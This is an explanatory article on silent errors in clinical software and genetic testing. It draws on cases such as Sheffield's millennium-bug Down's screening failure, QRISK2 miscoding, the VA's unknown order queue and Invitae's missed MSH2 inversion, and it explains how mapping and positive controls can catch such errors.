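# Silent errors in automated and AI-generated medical and genetic results

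## What a silent error is and how one passes through a clinic

Clinics and medical laboratories use software to turn measurements into results people can act on, such as a risk score, a reading of a scan, an interpretation of a gene or a letter to a patient. An automated result is any such output about a patient, whether or not AI produced it. A silent error is a wrong or missing result that looks normal and triggers no alarm at the time, so doctors and patients act on it. The problem is older than AI, and one well-documented case involves a program that a British hospital laboratory had been running since 1988.

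### Sheffield, January to May 2000

In the first five months of 2000, the immunology department of the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, told more than 150 pregnant women that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome (an extra copy of chromosome 21) when their risk was high. Chozos (2009) reconstructed the events from the official inquiry report (Ferres et al., 2001) in a doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service*.

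The screening test sorts women into a high-risk and a low-risk group but does not give a diagnosis. Staff offer the high-risk group amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus for genetic analysis. About 1 procedure in 200 causes a miscarriage, so most centers at the time set the cut-off for "high risk" between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300.

The laboratory's program, PathLAN, started from the risk for the woman's age, since Down's syndrome becomes much more common as mothers get older. It then adjusted that figure with a likelihood ratio, a number for how much more often her levels of certain blood markers occur in affected pregnancies than in unaffected ones. Written as odds:

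odds of Down's syndrome = odds for the mother's age × likelihood ratio from the blood markers

The relevant age is the mother's age at delivery, which the program calculated from her date of birth and an ultrasound estimate of the fetus's age.

An error in age alone can move a woman from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. This illustrative calculation uses the age risks and the 1 in 250 cut-off in Primary Care Notebook's *Interpretation of results from screening tests in Down's syndrome*. A woman of 40 with neutral markers (a likelihood ratio of 1) keeps the risk for her age, 1 in 100, which puts her in the high-risk group. If the program treats her as a woman of 20, her starting risk becomes 1 in 1,500, the neutral markers leave it there, and she is in the low-risk group. She would need markers that multiplied her odds by about six to get back over the cut-off. A few women do have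 such markers, so this kind of fault reduces the number of high-risk results without necessarily eliminating them.

PathLAN got the age wrong because of the "millennium bug". Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explained that many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so any calculation that spanned two centuries came out wrong. For a woman born in 1960 who gives birth in 2000, subtracting 60 from 0 gives an age of minus 60 instead of 40. The age a program then uses depends on how the programmer handled negative numbers, and Chozos does not give the age that PathLAN arrived at. Herbert (2000), in *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, described a 32-year-old woman whose risk the hospital first put at 1 in 570 and then recalculated as 1 in 150. If the rest of her record stayed the same, the faulty age had reduced her estimated risk almost fourfold.

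A risk of 1 in 570 is an ordinary result, so nobody could tell that it was wrong without repeating the calculation. The laboratory's staff could not see the calculation. Users had asked for a less cluttered screen, so the program displayed only "high-risk" or "low-risk".

A senior maternity nurse at a different hospital was the first to suspect a problem. In mid-January, about two weeks after the fault began, she thought that too few high-risk results were coming back and phoned the laboratory. She phoned again after seeing a result for an older woman that was far too low for her age. The laboratory officer who took the call asked the colleague who had tested PathLAN for millennium problems, and he said it was fine. The officer let the matter drop and did not enter the call in the book where staff were supposed to log reports of abnormal results.

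A midwife coordinator at a third hospital grew worried in April. She phoned twice in early May, and the second time she reached the same officer, who did not connect the two complaints. On May 17 she told the head of the department that she had gone five weeks without a high-risk result, when she normally expected five to ten a week. She followed up with a letter.

The laboratory could have known its rate of high-risk results before the midwife called. In April a staff member had asked a colleague to audit how many results were coming out high-risk, but the colleague had not thought it urgent. After the call, the head of the department insisted on seeing the audit. He received it as a note on his desk that read "1.7%", but according to Chozos he did not realize what the note was.

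An unrelated correction finally exposed the fault. On the same May 17, antenatal staff asked the laboratory to change two wrong dates of birth. The officer typed in the new dates and saw that the risks did not change. A missed phone call, a voicemail and several absences then took up most of another week. On May 23 a colleague read the audit properly and found that only about 2% of results since January had been high-risk. Primary Care Notebook gives the usual share as about 5%, so 4,000 tests should have produced about 200 high-risk results, but they had produced about 80. The next morning the man who maintained the program logged in and found and fixed the bug within 37 minutes. The search for the affected women took roughly another 12 hours.

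The laboratory did not act in January because the nurses phoned in a strong impression without figures, and different people took their calls. The laboratory also had a program that had worked for 12 years and a colleague who vouched for it. The inquiry, as quoted in The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, found that past success had "led to a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software". When the figures looked odd, staff assumed that a different mix of women was being screened, which was plausible, but nobody tested it.

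The sources disagree about how many women were affected and how their pregnancies ended. Chozos counts 158 women, of whom two gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. Herbert, writing a week after the repair, reported 154 women out of 4,000 tested for nine hospitals. The Independent, covering the inquiry report the following year, reported 150 women, four births and two abortions. Its "four births" may mean four affected pregnancies, two of which ended in abortion, which would match Chozos's figures, but the article does not say so.

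The sources also disagree about who discovered the fault. Thomas credits a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the women were still 18 to 35 weeks pregnant when the hospital contacted them. Both newspaper reports credit a routine audit and leave out the nurses. Chozos follows the inquiry's timeline paragraph by paragraph and is the better guide to the sequence of events.

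### What counts as a silent error

Chozos calls results like these "false yet plausible". Each result is plausible when viewed on its own. The two nurses noticed the problem because they compared a run of results with what they were used to seeing, and counting results this way is still one of the main ways to find such faults.

A missing result can be a silent error, just as a wrong one can. Chozos describes a hospital in Florida where the laboratory system printed a report of positive tests for sexually transmitted infections (STIs), along with the results of some other tests. A software fault left out the positive STI results, but the other results still filled the page, so the report looked the same as usual.

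Outages and visible malfunctions differ from silent errors because people notice them. When a system goes down, the people waiting for results soon realize that none are coming. A visible malfunction can have the same cause as a silent error. The millennium bug also produced a video rental bill for $91,250, which Thomas lists among the failures of January 2000. The store had charged a customer for keeping a film for 100 years, an obvious mistake. If PathLAN had printed "age: minus 60" on its reports, the fault would probably have lasted only a day.

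It is harder to distinguish a silent error from the ordinary mistakes of a sound test. Even with flawless arithmetic, Down's screening puts some affected pregnancies in the low-risk group, and most of the women in the high-risk group are carrying an unaffected child. These wrong results look normal too, but people have measured how often they happen, and a clinic can take that rate into account when it sets a cut-off or explains a result to a patient. Silent errors, in the sense used here, add to that rate because something in the chain is not working as designed. The ordinary mistakes also make them harder to notice, since a midwife who hears of one missed case can reasonably attribute it to the known limits of the test.

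### How often a sound test is wrong

Three numbers describe a test's limits. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. Unlike the other two, it depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100,000 people for a condition that affects 1 in 1,000, with a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 99%.

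| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Negative result | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 positive results, 99 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 9%. The other 999 are false positives, results that report a condition the person does not have. The one negative result in an affected person is a false negative. About ten out of eleven positive results from a "99% accurate" test can therefore be wrong, because so many more of the people tested are healthy than affected. The positive predictive value can be even lower in real screening. In studies of Down's screening that Contemporary OB/GYN summarized, between 1.2% and 3.8% of positive results were correct, depending on the cut-off.

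This is why nobody should act on a positive screening result as if it were a diagnosis. The same table also shows how a fault like Sheffield's stays hidden. If a bug cut the sensitivity from 99% to 50%, the test would miss half of the affected people. Fifty of them would get a negative result, but 99.95% of the 98,951 negatives would still be correct. A doctor who orders 500 of these tests a year would see one missed case about every four years. Software that returned "negative" for everybody would be right 99.9% of the time. So for a rare condition, the accuracy of nearly all the results is little evidence that the test is working.

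### What would justify trust

Trust here means willingness to act on a result without checking it. Every clinic needs a good deal of it because nobody has time to recalculate every risk by hand, so the basis for that trust matters.

Staff in Sheffield trusted PathLAN because it had worked well for 12 years and a colleague had vouched for it. The 12 years were real evidence that the program worked, but only for dates within a single century. The colleague had tested it, but evidently without comparing a calculated risk with a known correct answer for a delivery in 2000, because PathLAN would have failed that test. The laboratory's reaction to the nurses looks a lot like automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it.

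Better grounds for trusting the system would start with evidence that the version the clinic is running now gives right answers on patients like its own. A direct way to get that evidence is to run a positive control, a sample or test record with a known abnormal answer. For PathLAN, the control could have been an invented record for a 40-year-old woman with neutral markers and a due date in June 2000. A low-risk result would have revealed a fault. The officer who corrected the two dates of birth in May accidentally ran a rough version of this check. Running it deliberately in the first week of January would have taken minutes.

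The other half of the case is some reason to believe that someone would find a failure before it hurt many people. Outside checks help, though they can be slow. The Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital entered wrong information into its Down's risk calculation in July 2009. A national quality assurance service that reviewed laboratories every six months didn't find the mistake until October 2010, the Great Yarmouth Mercury reported, and the hospital had to recheck 2,247 tests. Written standards also help. NHS England's *Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome screening* (2013) sets requirements for software that does these calculations, which at least gives a buyer something to test against.

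A software update, a new group of patients or a change in the calendar date can each make this kind of trust unjustified, and the evidence for it then has to be gathered again.

### From order to action

A patient's result passes through six stages: order, sample, analysis, interpretation, delivery and action. A silent error can begin at any of them.

At the order stage, a clinician requests a test and supplies the details that later steps will need. In 2010, some pregnant women in the English East Midlands never got a Down's screening result because staff had left the request cards incomplete and the laboratory had done no analysis. The Northern Ireland Department of Health (2010) passed on a warning about this in a letter to its own health service. A woman who receives no result may assume that the screening found nothing wrong.

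Next, staff draw the sample, label it and send it off. A switched label leads to an accurate result for the wrong person, and no later step in the laboratory will find anything wrong with the measurement. In the analysis stage, instruments measure what is in the sample. The Sheffield hospital traced its error to the age variable, so there is no sign that its blood measurements were wrong. The PathLAN error occurred at the interpretation stage, where software or a specialist combines the measurement with other information to determine what it means.

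Delivery is the step in which the clinician and the patient learn what the result means. In January 1999 a breast screening service in west London sent a woman a letter saying her mammogram was normal, when it should have called her back for more tests. She moved house, and in October 2000 her new screening service compared the old images with its own and found the mistake. According to Chozos, investigators then reviewed more than 174,000 screening episodes and found 123 women who had not received the right result.

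The last stage is the action someone takes, or does not take, because of the result. In Sheffield, nobody offered the women an amniocentesis. By the time the hospital corrected the error, some of them were 35 weeks pregnant and no longer had the choices a correct result would have given them at 17 weeks.

Chozos tabulates five studies of laboratories from the 1990s, in which 32% to 75% of errors arose before the analysis, 13% to 32% during it and 9% to 31% after it. One, by Goldschmidt and Lent, found that about three-quarters of laboratory errors led to values still inside the normal range, which would not look wrong to anyone. The true share may be higher, since a study can only count the errors that somebody found.

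## Tracing a result through the software that carries it

The Sheffield fault was inside a single program. In a clinic today, a result usually passes through several programs, often from different companies, and many silent errors arise where data moves from one program to the next. Conventional software follows fixed rules, so someone with the right access can inspect what each step does to the data. Knowing which steps exist is harder, and a clinic needs a map of the result's path to find them.

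### Drawing the map

The simplest way to map a result's path is to follow a real order until the patient hears back, sitting with the people who do each job along the way. The map should list every system that stores or changes the result, and every code translation, where software converts one system's code for a drug, diagnosis or test into another's. It should also list default values, which the software fills in when nobody enters anything, and handovers, where responsibility passes from one person or program to another. For each entry, the person drawing the map asks what people would see if that step failed, and who could notice.

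Here is a simplified map for a blood potassium test at an invented clinic.

| Step | Possible failure | What people would see | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the test, and the form defaults to "nurse collects" | No nurse is working that day, so nobody draws blood | An order marked as placed | A patient who expected a blood draw |
| The order crosses to the laboratory's system | The message never arrives | "Pending" | Whoever is waiting for the result |
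| A printer labels the tube | It prints another patient's label | An ordinary result | A doctor who compares it with earlier results |
| The clinic's record translates the laboratory's test code | The laboratory has started using a new code that the clinic's table lacks | A potassium chart that shows only older values | Almost nobody |
| The record compares the value with a normal range | The range is wrong, so a dangerous value gets no red flag | A number in plain black type | A doctor who reads the number itself |
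| The record sends the result to the doctor's inbox | The doctor has left the clinic | "Delivered" | A patient who phones to ask |
| Software chooses a letter for the patient | It picks the wrong template | An official-looking letter | A patient who knows something that contradicts it |

The most worrying rows are those where a failure looks like normal operation and hardly anyone could notice it. Recording who maintains each step and when they last changed it also helps, because a step that worked last year may have stopped working after a change elsewhere.

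### QRISK2: a sound formula with the wrong inputs

British family doctors use QRISK2, a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The company ClinRisk produced a calculator for it, and another company, TPP, built the calculator into SystmOne, a patient record system used by about 2,600 practices. When a doctor opened the calculator, SystmOne filled it in from the patient's record. In April 2016 TPP discovered that SystmOne had been filling in some entries wrongly. Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that any score since 2009 might have been inaccurate.

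Practices record diagnoses as codes. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2 and SystmOne used a different set called CTV3, so a table was needed to translate between them. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the tool already lacked some clinical codes before its integration into SystmOne, and that translation errors made things worse. If a patient has a condition that raises the risk of heart disease, but the table has no entry for its code, the calculator scores the patient as if they didn't have it. The doctor sees an ordinary percentage, with no sign that information is missing. The MHRA (2016), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, confirmed that the errors could make a score too high or too low.

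Doctors who cleared the calculator and typed in the details themselves got correct scores, and so did anyone who used the online version. The formula was therefore sound, and a tester who typed in values by hand would have found nothing wrong. To catch this fault, a tester had to put an invented patient's conditions into the medical record, open the calculator the way a doctor would, and compare the score with the one produced by typing in the same details by hand.

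TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 per practice. Most of the differences were small, but even a small one matters if it moves a score across a treatment threshold. National guidance recommended offering statins to people whose risk was above 10% (20% until 2014) if lifestyle changes did not help or were unsuitable. An error that turns 11% into 9% can therefore keep a patient from being offered a statin, while a larger error that turns 30% into 26% probably changes nothing. So NHS England told practices to start with people who were not on statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

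The new scores could not fully correct the old ones. TPP calculated them from current records, so part of any increase might have come from the patient getting older or sicker since the original score. People already taking statins were even harder to assess. Some now scored below 10%, but the drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could say what they would have scored without it. Geddes's letter advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let patients choose between staying on the drug and trying a period without it. The MHRA called the overall risk low, which fits the small differences, but its statement does not include the number of people who missed a treatment they should have been offered.

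### Orders that went to a queue nobody knew about

On October 24, 2020, a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched to a new electronic record system made by Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. To order a scan or a follow-up appointment, a doctor had to pick a location from a drop-down menu. The software could deliver the order only if its tables matched that location to that kind of order, but the menu also listed unmatched locations. When a doctor chose one of those, the system showed the order as successfully placed but sent it to a holding list called the "unknown queue".

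Hospital staff did not know the queue existed, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022). The first sign of a problem was patients asking about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported a lost order four days after the switch to the new system, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000. By June 2021 the system had misrouted more than 11,000 orders, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. The VA's old system had never needed such a queue because it alerted doctors to invalid orders and prevented them from signing them.

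VA reviewers examined 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 adverse events: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the queue, but nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line with a plan to use a razor and was admitted to a psychiatric ward. In a case the reviewers classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for a clinic appointment. When a new doctor saw the patient in April 2022, the diabetes was still uncontrolled and the patient had newly diagnosed kidney disease caused by it. The record does not show whether earlier treatment would have prevented the kidney disease, but the case suggests that events classed as minor were not necessarily harmless.

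The VA's deputy secretary argued that the count should exclude the radiology orders because they were for walk-in patients. That would leave 2,512 unfilled orders. The inspectors replied that staff had to deal with all the radiology orders. Their figure is a fair count of misrouted orders, but it does not mean that 11,000 patients went without care.

The deputy secretary also defended the queue as a deliberate safety net for orders that the system could not deliver. Hospital leaders in the region wanted to keep it once they knew how to use it. But the queue works only if someone is assigned to empty it every day, and the inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about it before the switch.

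The VA and the inspectors also gave different figures for the size of the backlog. In June 2022 the head of the VA's records program told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had counted 522 that morning. Both figures may be right, because the deputy secretary's letter gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone, while the inspectors had counted orders at six medical centers.

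### The same queue in military hospitals

The US military uses the same Cerner software, and its version also has an unknown queue. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) found that 347,918 scheduling requests had gone to that queue between January 2021 and December 2023. Nobody at headquarters monitored it, and clinicians at the two hospitals the auditors visited had never heard of it.

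The auditors drew a random sample of 110 requests from those two hospitals and checked each patient's record. In 93 cases the patient had received the care, and in 13 the patient or the staff had canceled the request. The other four involved referrals to outside facilities, and the auditors could not tell whether those patients had received care. They found no patient who had missed care because of the queue. The clinicians said this was because the original order stayed in the patient's chart even when the scheduling request did not reach its destination, and the auditors confirmed that the order was in the chart for all 110.

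This is good evidence that patients are often treated even when a request is misrouted, but weaker evidence that the queue is safe. Even with no missed cases in a sample of 106, the true rate could be almost 3%, or about 75 of the 2,676 queued requests at the two hospitals. The auditors did not extend their results beyond the sample, because the military could not confirm that its list of requests was complete. They also reported whether patients had received care but did not measure how long they had waited, and the VA's reviewers had traced harm mainly to delay.

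The auditors still wanted the software to warn clinicians before a request went to the queue. The military's health agency offered to look into a warning that would still let the request go there. They had not settled the matter when the audit came out in July 2025.

### Cancer letters without a cancer test

The California company Grail sells Galleri, a blood test that screens for up to 50 types of cancer. PWNHealth, a separate telemedicine company, reviewed requests for the test, prescribed it and delivered the results. From May 10 to May 18, 2023, PWNHealth's misconfigured software sent about 400 people letters saying they might have cancer. More than half of them had not yet had their blood drawn, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Software glitch leads to 400 Grail patients getting bogus letters*. Grail learned of the letters on May 19 and began contacting the recipients.

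Anyone who had not given blood had good reason to doubt the letter. Those who had given blood were expecting a result, so the letter was convincing and the error was silent. Grail said that the letters had nothing to do with the accuracy of its test. Quality checks in the laboratory could not have caught the problem, because the fault was in the delivery step.

The letter software could have stopped the incorrect letters by checking, before it sent each one, that the person had a completed laboratory result and that the letter agreed with it. The first check would have stopped the letters to people who had given no blood. For people whose samples the laboratory had already analyzed, the software would also have needed to compare the letter's wording with the result.

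### When a connected system changes

Decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient, is especially vulnerable to changes elsewhere because it depends on data from many other systems. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues collected 68 faulty alerts from 14 American health care organizations. In 20 of them, the cause was a new code, a change in the values the rule expected, or the failure of an outside service. One hospital laboratory changed its thyroid test and renamed the code from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert that looked for the old code then kept prompting doctors to order a test their patients had just had. At another site, somebody changed the stored unit of weight from pounds to kilograms, and rules that calculated with weight malfunctioned.

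Users tend to complain about alerts that appear when they should not, as these did. Alerts that stop firing attract less attention. At one hospital, a link to an outside service that advised on scans failed for four days, and nobody complained.

A change can break a rule even when everyone involved does their job properly. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. The software identified those drugs by ingredient, including varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, the software automatically added it to the list of quitting drugs, and smokers who were prescribed it for dry eyes stopped triggering the alert. One of the researchers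 discovered this after seeing a Facebook ad for the spray and wondering how his hospital's software would classify it.

People who maintain alerts can't always rely on luck like that. Stone (2017), in *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system*, reported two failures, one caused by how an outside pharmacy system categorized drugs and the other by a new laboratory instrument. Stone recommended that the alert team include specialists who know these outside systems well. A clinic with a map can also have the laboratory and pharmacy notify that team before they change a code.

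The most serious example again comes from the VA, which was running its old and new record systems at different hospitals. Every drug has a VA identification number. When a doctor at a hospital with the new system prescribed a drug, the system sent the drug's number to a shared database. If the patient later went to a hospital with the old system, its software used the number to check any new prescription for interactions, duplicates and allergies.

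A coding error in the new system sent wrong numbers for certain prescriptions filled by mail. Patients received the right drugs, but safety checks at other hospitals used the wrong ones. *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (Case, 2024), given as testimony to Congress, dates the errors back to October 2020. Staff at a hospital with the old system noticed a faulty check in March 2023. A patch a week later corrected new prescriptions but not the old entries, and data for about 120,000 patients were still wrong when Case testified in February 2024.

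The search for the cause turned up other faults, including missing prescriptions and allergy warnings that failed to appear. The VA could not work out which patients these had affected, so it treated as at risk the roughly 250,000 people who had a prescription or a drug allergy recorded in the new system. One of the patients Case described had adrenal insufficiency, a condition in which the body makes too little of certain hormones, and depended on the steroid prednisone. When the patient entered a treatment program at a hospital that used the old system, staff there could not see the current prescription. A pharmacist and a nurse practitioner each checked the medication list, but the program did not give the patient the drug. By the fifth day the patient was behaving strangely. The patient eventually found the prescription on their own phone and had to go to an emergency room.

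Before the launch, testers had checked that data from the new system reached the shared database. According to a VA data official, nobody had checked whether the data were accurate when a doctor using the old system opened them. Anyone drawing a map should test each handover on the screen that the next person will use. The VA Office of Inspector General lists the correction of the transmitted medication data as completed in February 2025.

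### Where reported faults occur

Individual cases show how a path can fail but not which failures are most common. In *Beyond the Lab*, Liberatore (2018) analyzed 775 reports from Pennsylvania health care facilities in 2016 and 2017 in which information technology had contributed to a problem with a laboratory test. The largest group of problems arose while staff were ordering the test, collecting the sample or transporting it to the laboratory, and the smallest arose during the laboratory analysis. This agrees with most of the older studies that Chozos tabulated.

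Many reports described more than one problem, for a total of 917. These were the most common types:

| Type of problem | Number | Share of 917 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody entered wrong information | 293 | 32.0% | A technician recorded a negative test as positive |
| The software displayed or printed something wrongly | 181 | 19.7% | A positive blood culture appeared without its red flag |
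| Information failed to pass between systems | 69 | 7.5% | A result never reached the doctor's office |
| Somebody failed to update information | 63 | 6.9% | Staff did not release a standing order |

More than 99% of the reports described no harm to the patient. Three described harm, including one associated with a death after staff failed to perform a test that a doctor had ordered.

Like the older studies, this one could count only problems that somebody found and that staff recognized as partly caused by software. A typing error is easy to recognize once found, but a faulty translation table may go unreported for years, as one did with QRISK2. Even so, the figures suggest that a clinic should map the ordering and collection steps as carefully as the laboratory steps.

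### Deciding what to fix first

A complete map will show more possible failures than anyone has time to fix. One common way to rank them is failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers developed and hospitals later adopted. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber describe in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (2012) how a team from different professions maps a process, identifies what could go wrong, and rates each failure by its probability, severity and detectability.

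In the version that *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses, each rating runs from 1 to 10, and the team multiplies the three:

risk priority number = severity × frequency × detectability

A high detectability rating means, confusingly, that the failure is hard to detect. Here are two invented faults in a clinic's software.

| Fault | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Risk priority number |
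|---|---|---|---|---|
| The results screen freezes for a few minutes | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| After a code change, some positive results drop off the printed report | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |

On severity and frequency alone, the frozen screen scores higher than the missing results, 27 to 18, and it would probably also generate more complaints. With detectability included, the missing results score three times as high as the frozen screen. This makes sense because staff can work around a frozen screen within minutes, while the missing results could go on harming patients until somebody happened to find out.

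The VA usually rated adverse events only by severity and frequency. For the new record system it added detectability, and it rated the unknown queue as major in severity, frequent, and very difficult to detect, a combination that required immediate action. Even a good ranking method is of little use until somebody knows the hazard exists, and the VA made this assessment in late 2021, about a year after the technician reported the lost order.

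Critics of the method mainly object that multiplying the ratings makes them look more exact than they are. *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs*, which used the method in a hospital, acknowledges that multiplication gives the three factors equal weight, so a grave but rare event can score about the same as a milder, more frequent one. The ratings are also subjective. If a team decides that a doctor would probably notice the missing results and lowers their detectability rating from 9 to 3, the total falls to 54, the same as for the frozen screen. And because the numbers are only ranks, a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4 in any measurable sense.

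Dean Franklin and her colleagues concluded that little evidence supported using the method to rank failures numerically, though they thought the mapping stage was valuable. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (2015) found that a simpler scoring system could be useful to organizations with little expertise in the method, but that it separated failures less finely.

A clinic can keep the three ratings without multiplying them. Failures that could kill or permanently injure a patient and would probably go unnoticed should go at the top of the list, however rare they seem. The team can then rank the rest by discussion, recording the reason for each detectability rating and the person who is supposed to notice the failure. If nobody can name that person, the rating should be 10.

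## Checking whether a genetic test could have found the variant

A genetic variant is a difference between a person's DNA and a reference sequence, a standard human genome that laboratories use for comparison. A laboratory can miss a variant even when its machines are working, because the test could not read that stretch of DNA or detect that kind of change. A missed variant should get a detectability rating of 10 at almost any clinic, because the patient may stay healthy for decades or for life, and any illness that does come can look like bad luck. Whether a correctly detected variant causes disease is a separate question.

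### From DNA to a list of variants

Most clinical genetic tests read selected genes in short pieces. *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests highlight the importance of clinical* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory in California, does this. Technicians break the DNA into fragments of about 300 letters and add probes, short synthetic strands that stick to the genes of interest. They copy the captured fragments and load them into a sequencer, which reads 150 letters from each end. Other tests use amplification instead of probes. A pair of primers marks the two ends of a stretch of DNA, and a chemical reaction copies the DNA between them.

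Software does the rest. An alignment program finds where each read fits best in the reference sequence. A variant caller then lists the positions where the reads differ from the reference, and filters remove entries that are probably errors or lie outside the genes the doctor asked about.

| Step | How a real variant can vanish | How a false one can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Capture or amplification | No probe covers the region, or the variant stops a primer from attaching, so only the normal copy of the gene multiplies | The copying reaction introduces a wrong letter |
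| Sequencing | Too few reads cover the position | The machine misreads the same letter repeatedly |
| Alignment | Reads from the gene land on a near-identical stretch elsewhere | Reads from that other stretch land on the gene |
| Variant calling | The software treats the reads that carry it as noise | The software treats a recurring error as a real difference |
| Filtering | A strict filter discards it | A loose filter keeps an error |

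A genetic test can miss a variant if coverage, the number of reads that include the variant's position, is too low. People have two copies of most genes, so a variant in one copy should appear in about half the reads, but by chance it can appear in fewer. Suppose a variant caller needs at least three reads that show the variant. With 10 reads, it would miss the variant about 5.5% of the time. With 30 reads, it would miss it less than once in two million times. A test with high average coverage can still have few reads at some positions, so the average is a poor guide to coverage at any one position.

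An inversion is a large rearrangement in which a long stretch of DNA is reversed, but nearly all the letters inside it are normal. Short reads from the middle of the stretch align perfectly, and only reads that cross one of its two ends look odd. If the test has no probes at those ends, it can miss the inversion however deep the coverage.

### What "negative" covers

A negative result means only that the laboratory found nothing in the regions and variant types its test could read. Murphy (2019), in *Don’t Count on 23andMe to Detect Most Breast Cancer Risks, Study Warns*, describes Pamela Munster, a cancer doctor whose consumer test from 23andMe came back negative for BRCA1 and BRCA2. Certain variants in these two genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Two years after first sending in her saliva, she learned she had breast cancer, and a more complete test from another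 laboratory was positive.

23andMe's test had not malfunctioned, but it covered only three variants, most common among Ashkenazi Jews, and thousands of others exist. The testing company Invitae looked at more than 100,000 people who had taken its broader test and found about 5,000 with a variant that significantly raised their risk. The three-variant test would have missed nearly 90% of them (19% of the Ashkenazi Jews and 94% of everyone else). Invitae was a potential competitor, but outside geneticists told Murphy they found the work credible. 23andMe replied that it tells customers it tests for only three variants.

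Suppose a woman with no Ashkenazi ancestry has a 10% chance of carrying such a variant because of her family history. If a test misses 94% of carriers without that ancestry, a negative result lowers her chance only to about 9.5%. If the test missed 1% of them, a negative result would lower her chance to about 0.1%, but the laboratory would report "negative" in either case.

Limited tests can miss variants in genes other than BRCA too. People with variants in both copies of the MUTYH gene have an almost 100% lifetime risk of colorectal cancer, and a limited test would have missed 40% of them, according to the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2019).

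### Invitae, September 2016 to July 2017

Readers can check the limits a laboratory has disclosed, but a test can also have faults the laboratory doesn't know about. In 2017, Invitae discovered that its own test had been missing a variant it was supposed to detect.

The Boland inversion flips part of the MSH2 gene and causes Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of colorectal and several other cancers. Keown (2017), in *Error Forces San Francisco's Invitae to Retest 50,000 Saliva Samples*, reported that Invitae accidentally left out the components that detect this inversion when it adjusted its test to detect additional genetic traits. For 11 months the test could not find the inversion, though the rest of the test worked and the reports looked normal.

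A genetic counselor exposed the fault in the summer of 2017. According to Gizmodo's *A Genetic Testing Company Just Screwed Up 50,000 Cancer Screenings*, the counselor's patient had already tested positive at another laboratory. Murphy described a counselor who doubted negative results for two patients from a family with a history of Lynch syndrome. The accounts are compatible, and in both, someone outside the company had a reason to doubt a negative result.

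Invitae's statements, which appear in full in Dark Daily's *Genetic Testing Company Invitae Now Contacting Physicians about Possible False Negative Test*, put the inversion's frequency at 0.007% of inherited cancer tests. The company had to re-examine about 50,000 samples:

50,000 × 0.00007 = 3.5 expected positives

That is about one positive every three months. If positives arrive at random at that rate, a laboratory with a working test will see none in three months 38% of the time, and none in six months 15% of the time. The lack of positives was therefore weak evidence of a faulty test for most of the period. It would have become strong evidence only near the end, since a working test would produce no positives in 11 months just 3% of the time.

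The retesting found more cases than that. In Invitae's *Q3 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), the chief executive, Sean George, said that the company had confirmed more than 50,000 negatives and found eight patients with false negatives, with a handful of new samples still to collect. If the true average were 3.5, the chance of finding eight or more would be about 3%. Either the inversion was more common among Invitae's patients than the company had assumed, or some of the eight were relatives.

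The number of negatives in a row that should raise suspicion depends heavily on who takes the test. Espenscied (2015) reported the inversion in 9 of 587 patients (1.5%), in a group that included everyone whose doctor had ordered MSH2 sequencing. At that rate, 200 negatives in a row would be a warning sign, but at Invitae's estimated rate it would take about 43,000.

If Invitae had run a positive control, DNA from a known carrier, through the changed test, the false negative would have shown up in the first batch. GeneDx, another laboratory, says it compares each sample with positive and negative controls when it tests for this inversion (GeneDx, 2021). Each control checks only one variant, though, and no laboratory can run a control for every variant in a large panel. It makes sense to start with variants that depend on their own probes or primers, as the inversion did, because the rest of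 the test can work even if those are missing.

Invitae also redesigned the test to give different signals when the inversion was absent, when it was present, and when the laboratory had failed to capture the region. Its announcement suggests that the old version could not distinguish an absent inversion from a failed capture, a weakness of any test that treats the lack of a signal as a normal result.

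### False positives in consumer raw data

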